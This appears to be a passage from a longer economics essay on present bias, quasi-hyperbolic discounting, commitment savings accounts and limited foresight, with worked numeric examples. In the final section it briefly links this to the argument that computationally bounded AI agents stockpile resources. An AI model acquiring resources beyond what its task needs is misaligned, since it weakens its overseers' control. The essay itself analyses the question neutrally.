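Many Americans save less than they mean to. Angeletos, Laibson and colleagues (2001), in *The Hyperbolic Consumption Model*, cite a 1993 survey in which baby boomers reported what share of their income they thought they should save for retirement and what share they were saving. The median shortfall was 10 percent of income. A household can undersave by its own plan in this way even if it meets a life-cycle target. One explanation is present bias, which leads people to abandon their earlier plans.

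### The quasi-hyperbolic model

Economists usually assume exponential discounting, in which every further period of delay shrinks the value of utility by the same proportion. Strotz suggested in 1956 that people are more impatient about short delays than long ones. In 1968 Phelps and Pollak used a simple formula with this property to describe how one generation values the welfare of later ones. Laibson, in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997), applied it to one person's saving. At time t, the person tries to maximise

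u(c_t) + β[δu(c_{t+1}) + δ²u(c_{t+2}) + δ³u(c_{t+3}) + …],

where u(c) is the utility of consuming c. Delta (δ) is the ordinary discount factor per period, and beta (β) is a one-off weight on everything after now. If beta is 1, this is exponential discounting. If beta is below 1, the person has present bias. Angeletos and colleagues used a beta of 0.7 and a delta of 0.957 for periods of a year. A unit of utility is then worth 1 now, 0.67 in one year and 0.64 in two, so the first year of waiting costs far more than the second.

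People with such preferences can change their minds without learning anything new. Angeletos and colleagues describe a worker who can have a 15-minute break on one day or a 20-minute break the day after. Suppose a break's value is proportional to its length, beta is 0.7, and delta over one day is almost 1. When the first break is 100 days away, the two are worth 10.5 and 14, so the worker prefers to wait for the longer one. On the hundredth day, the short break is worth 15 and the long one is still worth 14, so the worker takes the short one.

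Ordinary impatience cannot explain this. As O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015) point out in *Present Bias*, it also does not easily explain any noticeable impatience over short delays. Someone who discounted exponentially and cared 1 percent more about today than tomorrow would value utility a year away at 0.99^365, or 2.6 percent, of its value now, and nobody seems to be that impatient.

The same reversal affects saving. Suppose an agent with logarithmic utility has 300 to spend over three periods, with no interest and a delta of 1. Without present bias, it would spend 100 in each period. With a beta of 0.7, it spends 125 in the first period and plans to spend 87.5 in each of the others. But when the second period becomes the present, the agent spends 102.9 of its remaining 175 and leaves 72.1 for the last period, 15.4 less than it planned. An agent with no present bias but a delta of 0.7 would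 save even less, spending 137.0, 95.9 and 67.1, but it would follow its original plan.

### Present bias and the response to risk

The two-period example from the first section shows what present bias does to a reserve. The agent has logarithmic utility and an income of 100 now, and can save or borrow without interest. Suppose that beta is 0.7 and delta is 1. If next period's income is certain to be 100, the agent chooses its saving s so that

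1/(100 − s) = 0.7/(100 + s).

Cross-multiplying gives 100 + s = 70 − 0.7s, so s is −17.6. The agent borrows 17.6, whereas a patient agent would neither borrow nor save.

If next period's income will be 150 or 50 with equal chance, the condition becomes

1/(100 − s) = 0.7 × [½ × 1/(150 + s) + ½ × 1/(50 + s)].

The expression in square brackets again reduces to (100 + s) / ((150 + s)(50 + s)). Cross-multiplying and collecting terms gives 1.7s² + 200s + 500 = 0. The solution that keeps consumption positive is s = −2.6, so the agent now borrows only 2.6.

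The last column below gives the results for a larger risk, an income of 180 or 20.

| Agent | Saving if next income is surely 100 | Saving if it is 150 or 50 | Saving if it is 180 or 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient (beta of 1) | 0 | 11.2 | 25.5 |
| Present-biased (beta of 0.7) | −17.6 | −2.6 | 15.1 |

With the smaller risk, the patient agent holds a reserve of 11.2, while the present-biased agent is 2.6 in debt. But the risk raises the present-biased agent's saving by 15.1, compared with 11.2 for the patient agent, because a bad outcome does more harm to an agent in debt. If the present-biased agent still borrowed 17.6, as it does without risk, a bad outcome would leave it only 32.4 to consume, and marginal utility rises steeply at such low consumption. Present bias can therefore eliminate a reserve without weakening the precautionary motive. With the larger risk, even the present-biased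 agent keeps a reserve.

With only two periods, a beta of 0.7 has the same effect as an ordinary discount factor of 0.7, so the example cannot separate present bias from impatience. In *Present Bias Unconstrained*, Maxted (2023) derived a more general result for agents with uncertain incomes, costly credit and several kinds of assets. As long as no hard borrowing limit binds, a present-biased agent spends a fixed multiple of what an otherwise identical unbiased agent with the same wealth would spend. If the agent is unaware of its bias, the multiple is 1/beta raised to the power of one over its relative risk aversion. With a beta of 0.7 and a risk aversion of 2, the biased agent spends about 20% more than the unbiased one.

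The multiple does not depend on how risky the agent's income is. So if extra risk makes the unbiased agent spend 10 less, it makes a present-biased agent with the same wealth spend about 12 less. Over time, the biased agent will have less wealth.

A borrowing limit can hide the response to risk, as it did for the impatient agent in the first section. This might partly explain why Hurst and colleagues found so little extra wealth among American employees with riskier incomes.

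### Little cash, large debts and a valuable house

A present-biased household is impatient about spending today but fairly patient about choices between later dates, so it tends to spend money it can easily reach. It is less likely to spend wealth held in a house or a pension, because most of the benefits come over many years and turning the asset into cash is slow or costly. Laibson compared such assets to the goose that laid golden eggs, which is worth much more kept alive than killed for a quick gain.

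Angeletos and colleagues tested this explanation by simulating 5,000 households with present bias and 5,000 without. The households could hold liquid savings, borrow on credit cards at a real interest rate of 11.75 percent, or buy an asset resembling a house. Selling that asset cost 10,000 dollars plus 10 percent of its value. The researchers chose delta separately for each group so that both reached their fifties with as much wealth, relative to income, as real households. Any remaining differences between the groups came from how they held their wealth and when they spent it.

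| | No present bias | Beta of 0.7 | US data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold more than a month's income in liquid assets | 73% | 40% | 43% |
| Carry credit card debt | 19% | 51% | 70% |
| Average credit card debt | $900 | $3,400 | over $5,000 |
| Liquid share of all assets | 51% | 41% | 10% |
| Extra spending per dollar of expected income growth | $0.03 | $0.17 | $0.19 to $0.33 |

The US figures for card debt cover only households with a credit card. The simulated present-biased households were closer to the data on every measure, but they still held a far larger share of their wealth in liquid form than real households did. The share of households with more than a month's income in liquid assets also rose too little with age. In the simulation it was 34 percent for those in their twenties and 46 percent for those aged 70 or over, compared with 19 and 71 percent among real households.

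Households' spending rises and falls with their income because they lack cash. Without money in the bank, someone with an expensive house and a nearly full credit card has to wait for next month's pay rise before spending more, and has to cut back in a bad month. In *Present Bias Amplifies the Household Balance-Sheet Channels of Macroeconomic Policy*, Maxted, Laibson and Moll (2025) likewise find that present bias substantially increases how much households spend out of extra money, in a model where they can borrow against their homes.

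It is less clear why present-biased people put so much into illiquid assets. The simulated households knew about their bias, so they valued a house partly because it made their wealth harder to spend. Maxted shows that this motive disappears if people can always borrow more or draw on liquid savings, because locking up wealth in one asset then doesn't limit their spending. People may simply want the higher return on illiquid assets. O'Donoghue and Rabin note that even those unaware of their bias might invest heavily in these assets, since they don't expect to need the money for a long time.

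Present bias helps explain why many households can meet a retirement target but hold too little in financial assets to meet their own emergency target. Ordinary impatience strong enough to empty a bank account should also reduce retirement wealth, but present bias can empty the account while reducing retirement wealth much less.

### Estimates from household debts and wealth

In *Estimating Discount Functions with Consumption Choices over the Lifecycle* (2023), Laibson, Lee and colleagues estimated beta and delta from this combination of debt and wealth. They studied US households that had a credit card and whose head had finished high school but not college. For each of four age groups, they measured the share of households that carried card debt from month to month, the average debt, and the average wealth of households with and without such debt. Half of those aged 51 to 60 carried card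 debt, yet these borrowers' wealth still averaged 4.65 times the average income of their age group.

Laibson and colleagues then simulated 10,000 households and searched for the preferences that best reproduced all 16 figures. The best fit had a beta of 0.53 (standard error 0.11), a delta of 0.99 and a relative risk aversion of 1.9. A household with these preferences gives next year about half as much weight as this year, but gives the year after almost as much weight as next year.

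With beta fixed at 1, the best-fitting delta was 0.96. The simulated households then built up roughly as much wealth as the data showed, but only 26 to 31 percent of them carried card debt, compared with 50 to 64 percent in the data. A lower delta would have led more of them to borrow but left them with too little wealth. Letting delta vary between households improved the fit, though not as much as giving every household the same present bias.

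This estimate depends heavily on interest rates. Laibson and colleagues assumed that card debt costs 11 percent a year after inflation and bankruptcies, and that illiquid assets return 5 percent. When they used another model's rates, with debt at 6 percent and illiquid assets returning 6.29 percent, the estimate of beta rose to 1.04. At those rates a patient household can sensibly borrow on a card rather than sell its house. Beliefs about returns could have a similar effect. The model without present bias fitted better when its households expected a higher return on illiquid assets than they received. Some of what looks like present bias might therefore be too much optimism about house prices.

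The length of a period also matters. The simulated households make one decision a year, so beta applies to everything beyond the current year. Maxted cites experiments suggesting that "now" lasts between a few hours and a week. O'Donoghue and Rabin warn that small daily lapses can look like a single large bias in monthly data. Laibson and colleagues therefore suspect that shorter periods would bring their estimate closer to 1.

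In most of their other checks, beta fell between about 0.3 and 0.8. For college graduates it was 0.79 with a standard error of 0.22, so this estimate is compatible with no present bias. Laibson and colleagues also list studies of other behaviour. Among people with low incomes, several studies of welfare recipients, tax refunds and payday loans estimated beta at between 0.34 and 0.5, but a study of when people file their taxes estimated it at 0.86. Another study of payday borrowers estimated it at between 0.74 and 0.83.

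The harm from present bias depends heavily on the exact value of beta. Maxted calculated the share of consumption people would give up in every period to gain perfect self-control. With a relative risk aversion of 2, that share is 2 percent for someone who has a beta of 0.75 and knows it, and 17.2 percent for someone who has a beta of 0.5 and doesn't know it.

### Choices between payments at different dates

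Many experiments try to measure patience by offering people a choice between a smaller payment soon and a larger one later. O'Donoghue and Rabin object that discounting applies to utility, not money. People who can borrow and save freely should take whichever payment is worth more at market interest rates, however impatient they are. If they want to spend the money early, they can take the later payment and borrow against it.

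In the two-period example with a guaranteed income of 100, the patient agent spends 100 in each period, while the present-biased agent borrows to spend 117.6 now and 82.4 later. After these choices, both are indifferent between one extra unit now and one extra unit later, so an experimenter would find them equally patient. If neither can borrow or save, the present-biased agent has to spend 100 in each period and would want 1.43 units later for giving up one unit now, which reveals its beta of 0.7. But under the same restriction, a patient agent whose income has temporarily dropped to 50 would want 2 units later and would appear more biased.

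Dean and Sautmann (2020), in *Credit Constraints and the Measurement of Time Preferences*, looked for this effect among 1,013 poor households in Mali. Each week for three weeks, they asked people to choose between an amount of money that day and 300 CFA francs (about 60 US cents) a week later. They also asked the same questions about payments one and two weeks away, and recorded each household's income, spending, savings and misfortunes.

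The households appeared more impatient in their choices after setbacks that raised their need for money, and more patient when they had higher income or more savings. They were also more impatient in weeks when they spent more, mainly because of misfortunes and the cost of food and other necessities. These results suggest that the households could borrow and save to some extent, but on worse terms as their savings ran down.

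A household in a bad week might take the smaller payment today but wait for the larger one when both are in the future, which looks like present bias but may only reflect that it expects next week to be better. Even when people who give impatient answers also have low savings, the lack of savings may be causing the impatience.

Still, Goda and colleagues found that money-based measures of beta averaged close to 1 in a US sample, but that differences between people strongly predicted their retirement savings. The objection also does not apply directly to estimates based on card debt and wealth, because the models behind them include borrowing costs and limits on credit. However, these estimates depend on getting those costs right.

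### Experiments with unpleasant work

Researchers can avoid much of this problem by asking people to divide up unpleasant work instead of money. People can't deposit or borrow hours of work, so a decision to put the work off is better evidence of their preferences.

Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2015) used both methods with college students. Their estimates of beta were 0.97 for money and 0.89 for work, according to Laibson and colleagues. Two later experiments in which students scheduled similar work gave estimates of 0.83 and 0.82. Present bias thus appears even in choices about work, where credit cannot explain it, but it is much weaker than the bias estimated from household debts.

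Students doing tedious tasks may not resemble middle-aged people with credit cards, and beta also applies over a different period. The gap between the estimates matters a lot for saving. In the two-period example with risky income, an agent with a beta of 0.89 saves 6.6, a little over half as much as the patient agent. With a beta of 0.53, it borrows 12.1. Present bias as strong as in the effort experiments would shrink reserves, but wiping them out would probably take a bias closer to the estimates from debt. Noisy estimates of the future can also make people look impatient, so some of the measured bias may come from limited foresight rather than from preferences.

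### When present-biased people save more

Lowering beta reduces saving in the example partly because it makes the whole future count for less. To isolate the effect of poor self-control, Salanié and Treich (2004), in *Over-Savings and Hyperbolic Discounting*, compared two people with the same present bias, one who can commit to a spending plan and one who can't but foresees the consequences.

The person who cannot commit knows that their future self will spend too much too soon. This overspending means each unit they save will do less good, which gives them less reason to save. But it also leaves them worse off in the future, much as a lower income would, which gives them more reason to save. Salanié and Treich proved that the second effect is stronger when prudence is less than twice risk aversion. For the standard family of utility functions, this condition holds when relative risk aversion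 is above 1. With logarithmic utility, where relative risk aversion is exactly 1, the two effects cancel out.

The estimates of risk aversion in earlier sections, 1.4 and 6.3, are above 1, as is the 1.9 that Laibson and colleagues found. By this benchmark, people who foresee their lack of self-control should usually oversave, though the amount can be very small. In the three-period example, with a total of 300, a beta of 0.7 and a risk aversion of 2, someone who can't commit saves 188.1 in the first period, compared with 187.8 for someone who can. Without present bias, either would save 200.

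Groneck, Ludwig and Zimper (2017), in *The Impact of Biases in Survival Beliefs on Savings Behavior*, conclude that quasi-hyperbolic discounting cannot produce oversaving. They measure oversaving against a different benchmark, a household with no present bias and accurate beliefs about how long it will live. Both conclusions can be true, because in the example 188.1 is more than 187.8 but less than 200. By their benchmark, present bias cannot explain why some older people keep so much wealth. They look instead to the tendency of people over about 70 to overestimate their chances of living much longer.

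## People who foresee their own weakness, and savings they cannot touch

Two people with the same present bias may save differently if only one of them knows about it. The one who expects to overspend next year can prepare, for instance by putting money in an account that doesn't allow withdrawals that year. The other expects to behave well and so sees no need to prepare.

*Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) called the two types sophisticates and naifs, who differ in what they expect their future beta to be. A sophisticated person with a beta of 0.7 expects it to still be 0.7 next year. A naive person with the same beta expects it to be 1, and so expects to carry out any plan they make today. A partly naive person knows temptation will come but underestimates it, and might expect a beta of 0.8.

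O'Donoghue and Rabin think that most people only partly foresee their own weakness. People who join a Christmas club, which holds their savings until the holidays, seem to expect temptation. But many smokers repeatedly fail to quit and still predict that they will have the willpower tomorrow.

### How awareness changes saving

One of O'Donoghue and Rabin's examples shows that awareness can raise or lower saving. A person has one dollar to spend in one of three periods, and spending it is worth 6 in the first, 11 in the second and 21 in the third. Beta is 0.5 and delta is 1.

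Without present bias, the person would wait for the 21. A naive person also waits at first, because half of 21 is 10.5, which is more than 6. But in the second period they can have 11 immediately, which is more than 10.5, so they spend the dollar. A sophisticated person foresees that waiting would bring them only the 11, which is worth 5.5 to them now, so they take the 6.

Now suppose the person has two dollars, and spending a second dollar in the same period adds nothing. The naive person spends one immediately and plans to keep the other for the third period, since 6 plus 10.5 is more than the 16 they would get from keeping both. They then spend the other dollar in the second period. The sophisticated person knows they would spend a single remaining dollar in the second period, so spending one now would be worth only 6 plus 5.5. They keep both, because they will then spend only one in the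 second period and have the other left for the third.

| Person | One dollar: when spent | Total value | Two dollars: when spent | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No present bias | Third period | 21 | Second and third | 32 |
| Naive | Second | 11 | First and second | 17 |
| Sophisticated | First | 6 | Second and third | 32 |

Awareness of one's own weakness reduces saving when a person has one dollar, because a later self will waste the money anyway, but increases saving when they have two, because the extra dollar protects the later self. Slightly overestimating one's own beta is enough to remove this effect. Anyone who believes their beta will be above 11/21 (about 0.524) expects to keep a single dollar in the second period, and so behaves exactly like a fully naive person.

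Sophisticated people can even save more than people without present bias. O'Donoghue and Rabin give an example that depends on spending being worth more in some periods than in others. They suspect, but have not proved, that this cannot happen if people value spending the same way in every period.

In more ordinary saving problems, foreseeing one's own overspending makes little difference by itself. In the previous section's three-period example with a risk aversion of 2, a sophisticated agent, which foresees that it will overspend, at first saves only slightly more than an agent that can commit to a plan. A naive agent at first saves the same as the agent that can commit, because it expects to keep to its plan. Both the naive and the sophisticated agent then overspend in the second period. The naive agent planned to leave 93.9 for the last period but leaves 85.5, and the sophisticated agent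 leaves 85.7. To do much better, an agent needs some way to restrict its later choices.

### Who keeps to a plan

Researchers have sometimes classed people as sophisticated, or aware of their own weakness, if they pay for a commitment device, which restricts their later choices. But the device also affects saving, so the effect of awareness is hard to isolate. In *Sticking to Your Plan*, Kuchler and Pagel (2019) instead inferred awareness from everyday spending. They studied 516 Americans who had joined a website that helps people pay off credit cards. Each user stated how much debt they planned to pay off every month, and the website recorded their account transactions. The average user planned to reduce their debt by $2,482 over the first 90 days but managed $734.

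Kuchler and Pagel measured how much each user's spending on things like restaurant meals and groceries rose in the week after payday, which they took as a sign of impatience. They then checked whether the rise was smaller when the user had more money available. It should be smaller for sophisticated people, who know that a later self who is well off will waste less of each extra dollar, and so have more reason to save some for later. Naive people don't expect to waste money, so having more of it shouldn't make them more patient. Since a low balance may result from earlier spending, Kuchler and Pagel relied on changes in users' balances caused by rent and other regular bills.

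By this test, about half the users were sophisticated. For each dollar they had planned to pay off in the first 90 days, sophisticated users paid off 55 cents and naive users 18 cents. Over 180 days the figures were 52 and 13 cents. The two groups had similar incomes, debts and plans, so the sophisticated users had not set themselves easier targets.

These people had sought help with debt, and a test based on one person's spending will misclassify some of them. Still, a payday spending pattern probably wouldn't predict who keeps to a repayment plan unless both had something to do with self-control. Awareness didn't eliminate the problem, since among sophisticated users, the more impatient ones paid off less. In Kuchler and Pagel's simulations with a beta of 0.8, naive people repay 40 percent less than people without present bias, and sophisticated people repay 33 percent less.

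### Why few people pay for commitment

If many people know they lack self-control, they should want commitment devices. Yet Kuchler and Pagel, citing a 2015 paper by Laibson, describe the take-up of costly ones as puzzlingly low. A model in *When Commitment Fails* (John, 2018) suggests some reasons.

Suppose a person earns 100 in each of two periods, with a 20 percent chance each time that the income doesn't arrive. They would like to buy something that costs 160 and is worth 170 to them. To afford it in the second period, they must save 60 in the first. Saving raises the average value of the second period from 80 to 148 (170 if they are paid, 60 if they are not), so they give up 60 now for an extra 68 later. Someone without present bias would save, but someone with a beta of 0.7 values the 68 at only 47.6 and spends the money.

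Before the first period, this person can sign a contract with a penalty for failing to save. A penalty of 12.4 just covers the gap between 47.6 and 60, but it also applies if their income doesn't arrive and they can't save. Judged in advance, the plan is worth 6.4 (an 80 percent chance of gaining 8). The risk of the penalty reduces that by 2.5, so signing is worth 3.9.

| True beta | Believed beta | Penalty chosen | What happens | Expected gain |
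|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 12.4 | Saves, and pays only if income fails | 3.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 5.6 | Doesn't save, and pays | −5.6 |
| 0.7 | 1 | None | Doesn't save | 0 |
| 0.35 | 0.35 | None | Doesn't save | 0 |

The naive person in the third row doesn't sign because they expect to save without a contract. The person in the last row knows they need one, but it would take a penalty of 36.2 to make them save, and a 20 percent risk of paying that penalty costs them more than the plan is worth. People without present bias don't need a contract. That leaves few people who should sign, and a large penalty deters more of them when their incomes are insecure.

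The partly naive person does sign, but chooses a penalty that is too weak and ends up worse off than with no contract. People can therefore want a commitment contract because they misunderstand themselves, so wanting one is poor evidence of self-knowledge. John adds, again citing Laibson, that people can make the same mistake if they are overconfident about their income or their ability to pay attention.

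### A locked account in the Philippines

Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, worked with a rural bank on the Philippine island of Mindanao to test whether people would choose to lock up their own savings. They surveyed 1,777 current and former clients and offered a randomly chosen group a new account. Clients who opened one could not withdraw money until they reached a date or balance they had chosen. The account paid the same 4 percent interest as an ordinary one, so the return gave clients no reason to prefer it. Clients could also buy a box for small change that only the bank could unlock.

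Of those who received the offer, 28 percent opened an account. Ashraf and colleagues had asked everyone to choose between a smaller sum of money sooner and a larger sum later. Women whose answers suggested present bias were about 16 percentage points more likely to open an account than other women. Among men the difference was small and could have been due to chance.

After a year, average balances had grown by 411 pesos (about $8) more among people who had received the offer, including those who turned it down, than in the control group. The difference was about 80 percent of their average starting balance. A few clients accounted for much of the gain. Half the accounts received no deposit after the opening one, and only six of the 62 clients who had chosen a target amount had reached it.

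Part of the increase might have come from the bank's visit rather than the lock. To test this, Ashraf and colleagues had the bank visit a third group, encourage them to save and help them set goals, without offering them the account. Clients who were offered the locked account did not save significantly more on average than this group, but they were 6 percentage points more likely to raise their savings by at least a fifth. The lock itself probably helped some clients, though how much it helped is less certain.

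In a follow-up, *Household Decision Making and Savings Impacts* (2006), the same researchers found that after two and a half years the gain had fallen to 33 percent and was no longer statistically significant. Even the keenest savers seldom used the account after the first year. Ashraf and colleagues suggest that the bank may have needed to prompt clients to set a new goal, which would probably cost more than the bank could earn from such small deposits. They found no sign that people had saved less elsewhere during the first year.

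The follow-up also found that married women who received the offer gained more say over household decisions. Some may therefore have wanted the lock to protect their money from relatives rather than from themselves. In that case, opening an account is weak evidence that they foresaw their own present bias.

### Contracts that people failed to keep

John worked with another bank on Mindanao to test a stricter account. All 913 people in the study made a savings plan for a coming expense, such as school fees or house repairs, and received an ordinary account with 100 pesos in it. The bank then offered half of them a contract to make regular deposits. Those who accepted set their own penalty for default, which would go to charity. The bank offered another quarter an account with the kind of withdrawal limit that Ashraf and colleagues had tested.

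| Offer | Accepted | Average extra savings by the goal date | Outcome among those who accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular deposits with a penalty | 27% | 429 pesos | 55% defaulted |
| Withdrawal limit | 42% | 148 pesos | 79% made no deposit after the first |

Each figure for extra savings compares the average for everyone who received that offer with the average for people who got only the plan and the ordinary account. The contract with regular deposits raised savings about three times as much as the withdrawal limit did. But most of those who signed it lost money, usually between 150 and 300 pesos, or about a day's wage. More than half of the defaults happened right after the client opened the account, so few of these clients had built up any savings first.

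Most clients either stopped right away or completed the whole plan. Bad luck could explain some defaults, but it would have spread them out over time. John also estimated how aware people were of their present bias by combining their choices between payments with their answers about temptation. For a given level of bias, more aware people were less likely to sign, but those who did chose higher penalties and defaulted less. The model predicts this pattern if many clients were partly naive and chose penalties too small to work.

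Many people fail to keep other kinds of commitment too. John cites a study in which smokers deposited money that they would lose if they failed a nicotine test six months later, and 66 percent of them failed. But data-entry workers who could choose a daily target, and lose half their pay if they missed it, met 97 percent of their targets. Their penalties were large, and they had set cautious targets.

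### Save More Tomorrow

People can commit to saving without agreeing to a penalty. *Save More Tomorrow* (Thaler and Benartzi, 2004) describes a plan in which employees agree in advance to put part of their future pay rises into a retirement account. *Behavioral Economics and the Retirement Savings Crisis* (Benartzi and Thaler, 2013) reports that 78 percent of those offered the plan at the first company joined. Their average saving rate rose from 3.5 to 13.6 percent of pay in 40 months.

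The delay matters because beta reduces the value of the spending given up and the benefit of saving equally when both are in the future, so a present-biased person can agree to start saving next year as readily as anyone else. Each increase takes only part of a pay rise, so employees' take-home pay never falls. Once enrolled, they stay in the plan until they reach a limit or opt out, and people who put off unpleasant tasks tend to put off opting out too.

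Because employees can leave at any time, the plan preserves their flexibility and helps even those who do not foresee their own weakness. It is less certain how much the plan itself raised saving. Thaler and Benartzi did not assign employees to it at random, so those who joined may already have wanted to save more. Ashraf and colleagues also note that the study could not show whether members saved less elsewhere or borrowed more.

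### Why automatic enrolment does less in the long run

Automatic enrolment relies on delay even more. The employer signs workers up for a retirement plan, and they stay in it unless they opt out. This greatly increases participation at first, but several studies, including one by Choukhmane, suggest that the average effect may be modest in the long run. *Present Bias Causes and Then Dissipates Auto-Enrollment Savings Effects* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2022) cites these studies and models how present bias could produce both results.

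Changing a contribution rate takes a little effort now and brings benefits later, so a naive worker keeps putting it off while always meaning to do it soon. In the model, naive workers never sign up for a plan themselves and never leave one their employer has enrolled them in. Fully sophisticated workers would not keep delaying, so automatic enrolment would have little effect on them.

When workers change jobs, their savings move to an individual retirement account, which they can draw on early with a 10 percent penalty. The same bias that kept them enrolled now leads them to spend the money. In the model, workers change jobs every five years and save 3 percent of their pay by default. Those with a beta of 0.65 spend everything they saved in each of their first five jobs. Those with a beta of 0.58 or lower reach retirement with only the savings from their last job.

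A study that measures only contributions to the current employer's plan will miss these withdrawals and overstate what automatic enrolment achieves. The gap may also narrow if workers who have to sign up eventually do so, although in the model they never do. We cannot use the model to estimate the size of the long-run effect, because it assumes that every worker is fully naive and never has an unexpected expense.

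### When the locked money is needed

A complete ban on early withdrawals would solve the problem that Beshears and colleagues describe if people never had unexpected expenses, such as medical bills. They acknowledge that access to savings can be useful when such expenses arise.

Running short of money in an emergency can do more harm than overspending. Suppose an agent with logarithmic utility has 100 to last two periods, with no interest and a delta of 1. A lock on the money would release 50 in each period. Without it, an agent with a beta of 0.7 spends 58.8 in the first period and leaves 41.2 for the second. If an emergency in the first period costs 30, the agent with the lock has only 20 left to live on in that period and 50 in the next. Without the lock, it can spend 41.2 and then 28.8, which is much better even though it still overspends.

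Whether the lock is worth having depends on the chance of an emergency. The table shows outcomes for three values of beta from the previous section, valued by the agent's preferences beforehand, when it gives both periods equal weight.

| Beta | The lock helps if the chance of an emergency is below |
|---|---|
| 0.89 (from experiments with unpleasant work) | 2% |
| 0.7 | 16% |
| 0.53 (from household debts and wealth) | 49% |

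An agent with a weak bias should hardly ever accept a lock this strict, while one with a strong bias should accept it even if emergencies are fairly common. Fulford and Low found that most American households have a significant unexpected expense in a given year. Many of these expenses would be smaller than the one in the example.

People can also lock up part of their savings and keep the rest within reach, or allow exceptions. The first Philippine bank would release money early for a medical emergency, a death in the family or a move out of the area, if the client brought a document to prove it. Such exceptions cover only the emergencies that someone foresaw, which in this case did not include a broken motorcycle.

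A bounded agent that understands its own limits can therefore correct for some of them, but it usually has to give up some flexibility in an emergency. To judge whether this is worthwhile, it needs to know both how likely emergencies are and how strong its bias is.

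## Limited foresight and attention can lower saving or raise it

Present bias could persist in an agent with unlimited computation, but poor foresight and scarce attention are limits on thinking, so they are more relevant to the argument that an agent with limited computation will stockpile resources. In some economists' models of these limits, a perfectly patient agent saves too little because it cannot see the future clearly, while in others an agent saves more because it knows that it is missing things.

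### Blurred estimates of the future

*Myopia and Discounting* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2017) describes an agent that cares as much about the future as about the present. The agent estimates what a future event will be worth by imagining it, and these estimates are right on average but noisy. It combines each estimate with a prior, which is its belief about what events of that type are usually worth, and gives the estimate less weight when it is noisier.

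Suppose the true values of such events vary around the prior mean with variance V, and the variance of the noise grows by N with each period of delay. For an event t periods away, the noise then has variance Nt. If both follow normal distributions, Bayes' rule weights each source of information by one divided by its variance. The share of the weight that goes to the agent's own estimate is therefore

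(1/Nt) / (1/Nt + 1/V) = V / (V + Nt) = 1 / (1 + αt), where α = N/V.

The agent puts the rest of the weight on the prior mean. If that mean is zero, an event that will be worth 10 seems on average to be worth 10/(1 + αt). Gabaix and Laibson call this as-if discounting, because the agent looks impatient but has no preference for the present.

With an alpha of 0.25, an outcome gets a weight of 0.8 if it is one period away, 0.5 if it is four periods away, and 0.25 if it is twelve periods away. The first period of delay reduces the weight by 20 percent, while the thirteenth reduces the remaining weight by only about 6 percent. This is hyperbolic discounting, in which impatience falls as the delay grows. If the noise is equally large at every future date, the result is the quasi-hyperbolic formula from the section on present bias. For example, noise with three sevenths of the prior variance gives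 every future outcome a weight of 0.7, as a beta of 0.7 does.

The effect on saving is also similar. If the agent with logarithmic utility and 300 to spend over three periods without interest gives the next two periods weights of 0.8 and 0.67, it spends 121.6 in the first period, instead of the 100 it would spend with equal weights. It plans to spend 97.3 in the second period and 81.1 in the third, but when the second period arrives, it spends 99.1 and leaves 79.3.

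### Why better forecasters look more patient

An agent that forecasts more accurately has a lower alpha, so it gives the future more weight even with the same preferences. Gabaix and Laibson cite several studies in which people who scored higher on intelligence tests made more patient choices, but such people may also have more money, which would make waiting easier. Experiments that change how well someone understands a choice are more convincing. In one, people who had an hour to think before dividing up a task chose more patiently than those who had to decide at once. Monkeys offered an abstract choice on a computer discounted rewards by about 10 percent per second, but hardly discounted at all when the same choice resembled foraging.

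These agents can also reverse their choices. With an alpha of 0.25, a reward of 15 in four periods seems to be worth only 7.5, so the agent prefers 10 now. If both rewards are 20 periods further away, the 10 seems to be worth 1.7 and the 15 seems to be worth 2.1, so the agent prefers to wait for the larger reward. It will change its mind as the smaller reward approaches, because it can then see that reward more clearly.

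A present-biased person who foresaw such a reversal might pay to prevent it. An agent with blurred foresight would not, because it expects to have better information when it makes its later choices. It needs a better forecast instead. Consistent with this, Enke and Graeber (2022) found in *Noisy Cognition and Intertemporal Choice* that people who were unsure of their choices were twice as likely to change them to follow economists' advice. The low demand for commitment devices is therefore weak evidence that people are present-biased and unaware of it, since some may have a forecasting problem instead.

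### What the agent assumes about the rest

Noise reduces the weight an agent gives the future only because the agent's estimates move toward zero. Gabaix and Laibson illustrate this with a driver who has a poor view of a distant pothole. Hitting it would lower the driver's utility by 4 and swerving now would lower it by 2, but most potholes lower it by only 1. If the driver gives a tenth of the weight to what they see and the rest to the typical pothole, they expect a loss of 1.3 on average and don't swerve. In a town where most potholes lower utility by 5, a driver with the same poor view would swerve.

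Gabaix and Laibson give reasons for a prior near zero. For example, good and bad events are both common, and even a pleasant event uses up time. But saving requires a prior about how useful extra consumption will be. Their extension to saving assumes that the agent initially expects extra consumption to make no difference on average. This keeps the mathematics simple, but an agent with any experience of money should expect more money to be useful.

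In the two-period example, suppose the agent has logarithmic utility and a riskless income of 100 in each period, and that consumption will be as valuable next period as it is now. With perfect foresight, it would save nothing. Now suppose it gives its own estimate a weight of 0.8 and its prior 0.2.

| Prior belief about the value of consumption next period | Weight it gives next period, on average | Saving |
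|---|---|---|
| Worth nothing | 0.8 | −11.1 |
| Worth as much as now | 1 | 0 |
| Worth half as much again as now | 1.1 | 4.8 |

The same noise can therefore produce borrowing, no change or extra saving. An AI agent would be in the last row if it had learned that its tasks usually require more resources than they seem to.

Gabaix and Laibson also consider an agent that predicts the future by combining separate factors but has time to think of only some of them. If a household thinks of half the things that could raise its expenses next year, its plans respond on average half as strongly as they should to what will actually happen. It assigns the needs it fails to imagine their average value, so it can still provide for needs it cannot name if it has learned that there are usually some. Agents may also use the present as a guide, which works well for needs that persist but badly for emergencies,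 since a car that runs well today may still need repairs next year.

Agents with a short planning horizon need a similar default for whatever lies beyond it. In the three-period example, an agent that looks one period ahead and ignores the rest spends 150, then 75, then 75. In *Bounded Foresight Equilibrium in Large Dynamic Economies with Heterogeneous Agents* (Islah and Light, 2025), agents instead forecast interest rates and other conditions for a few periods and assume that conditions stay constant after that, much as some game-playing programs search a few moves ahead and then rely on a stored valuation. A short horizon therefore does not by itself imply low saving, although these agents' plans still change as the horizon moves forward.

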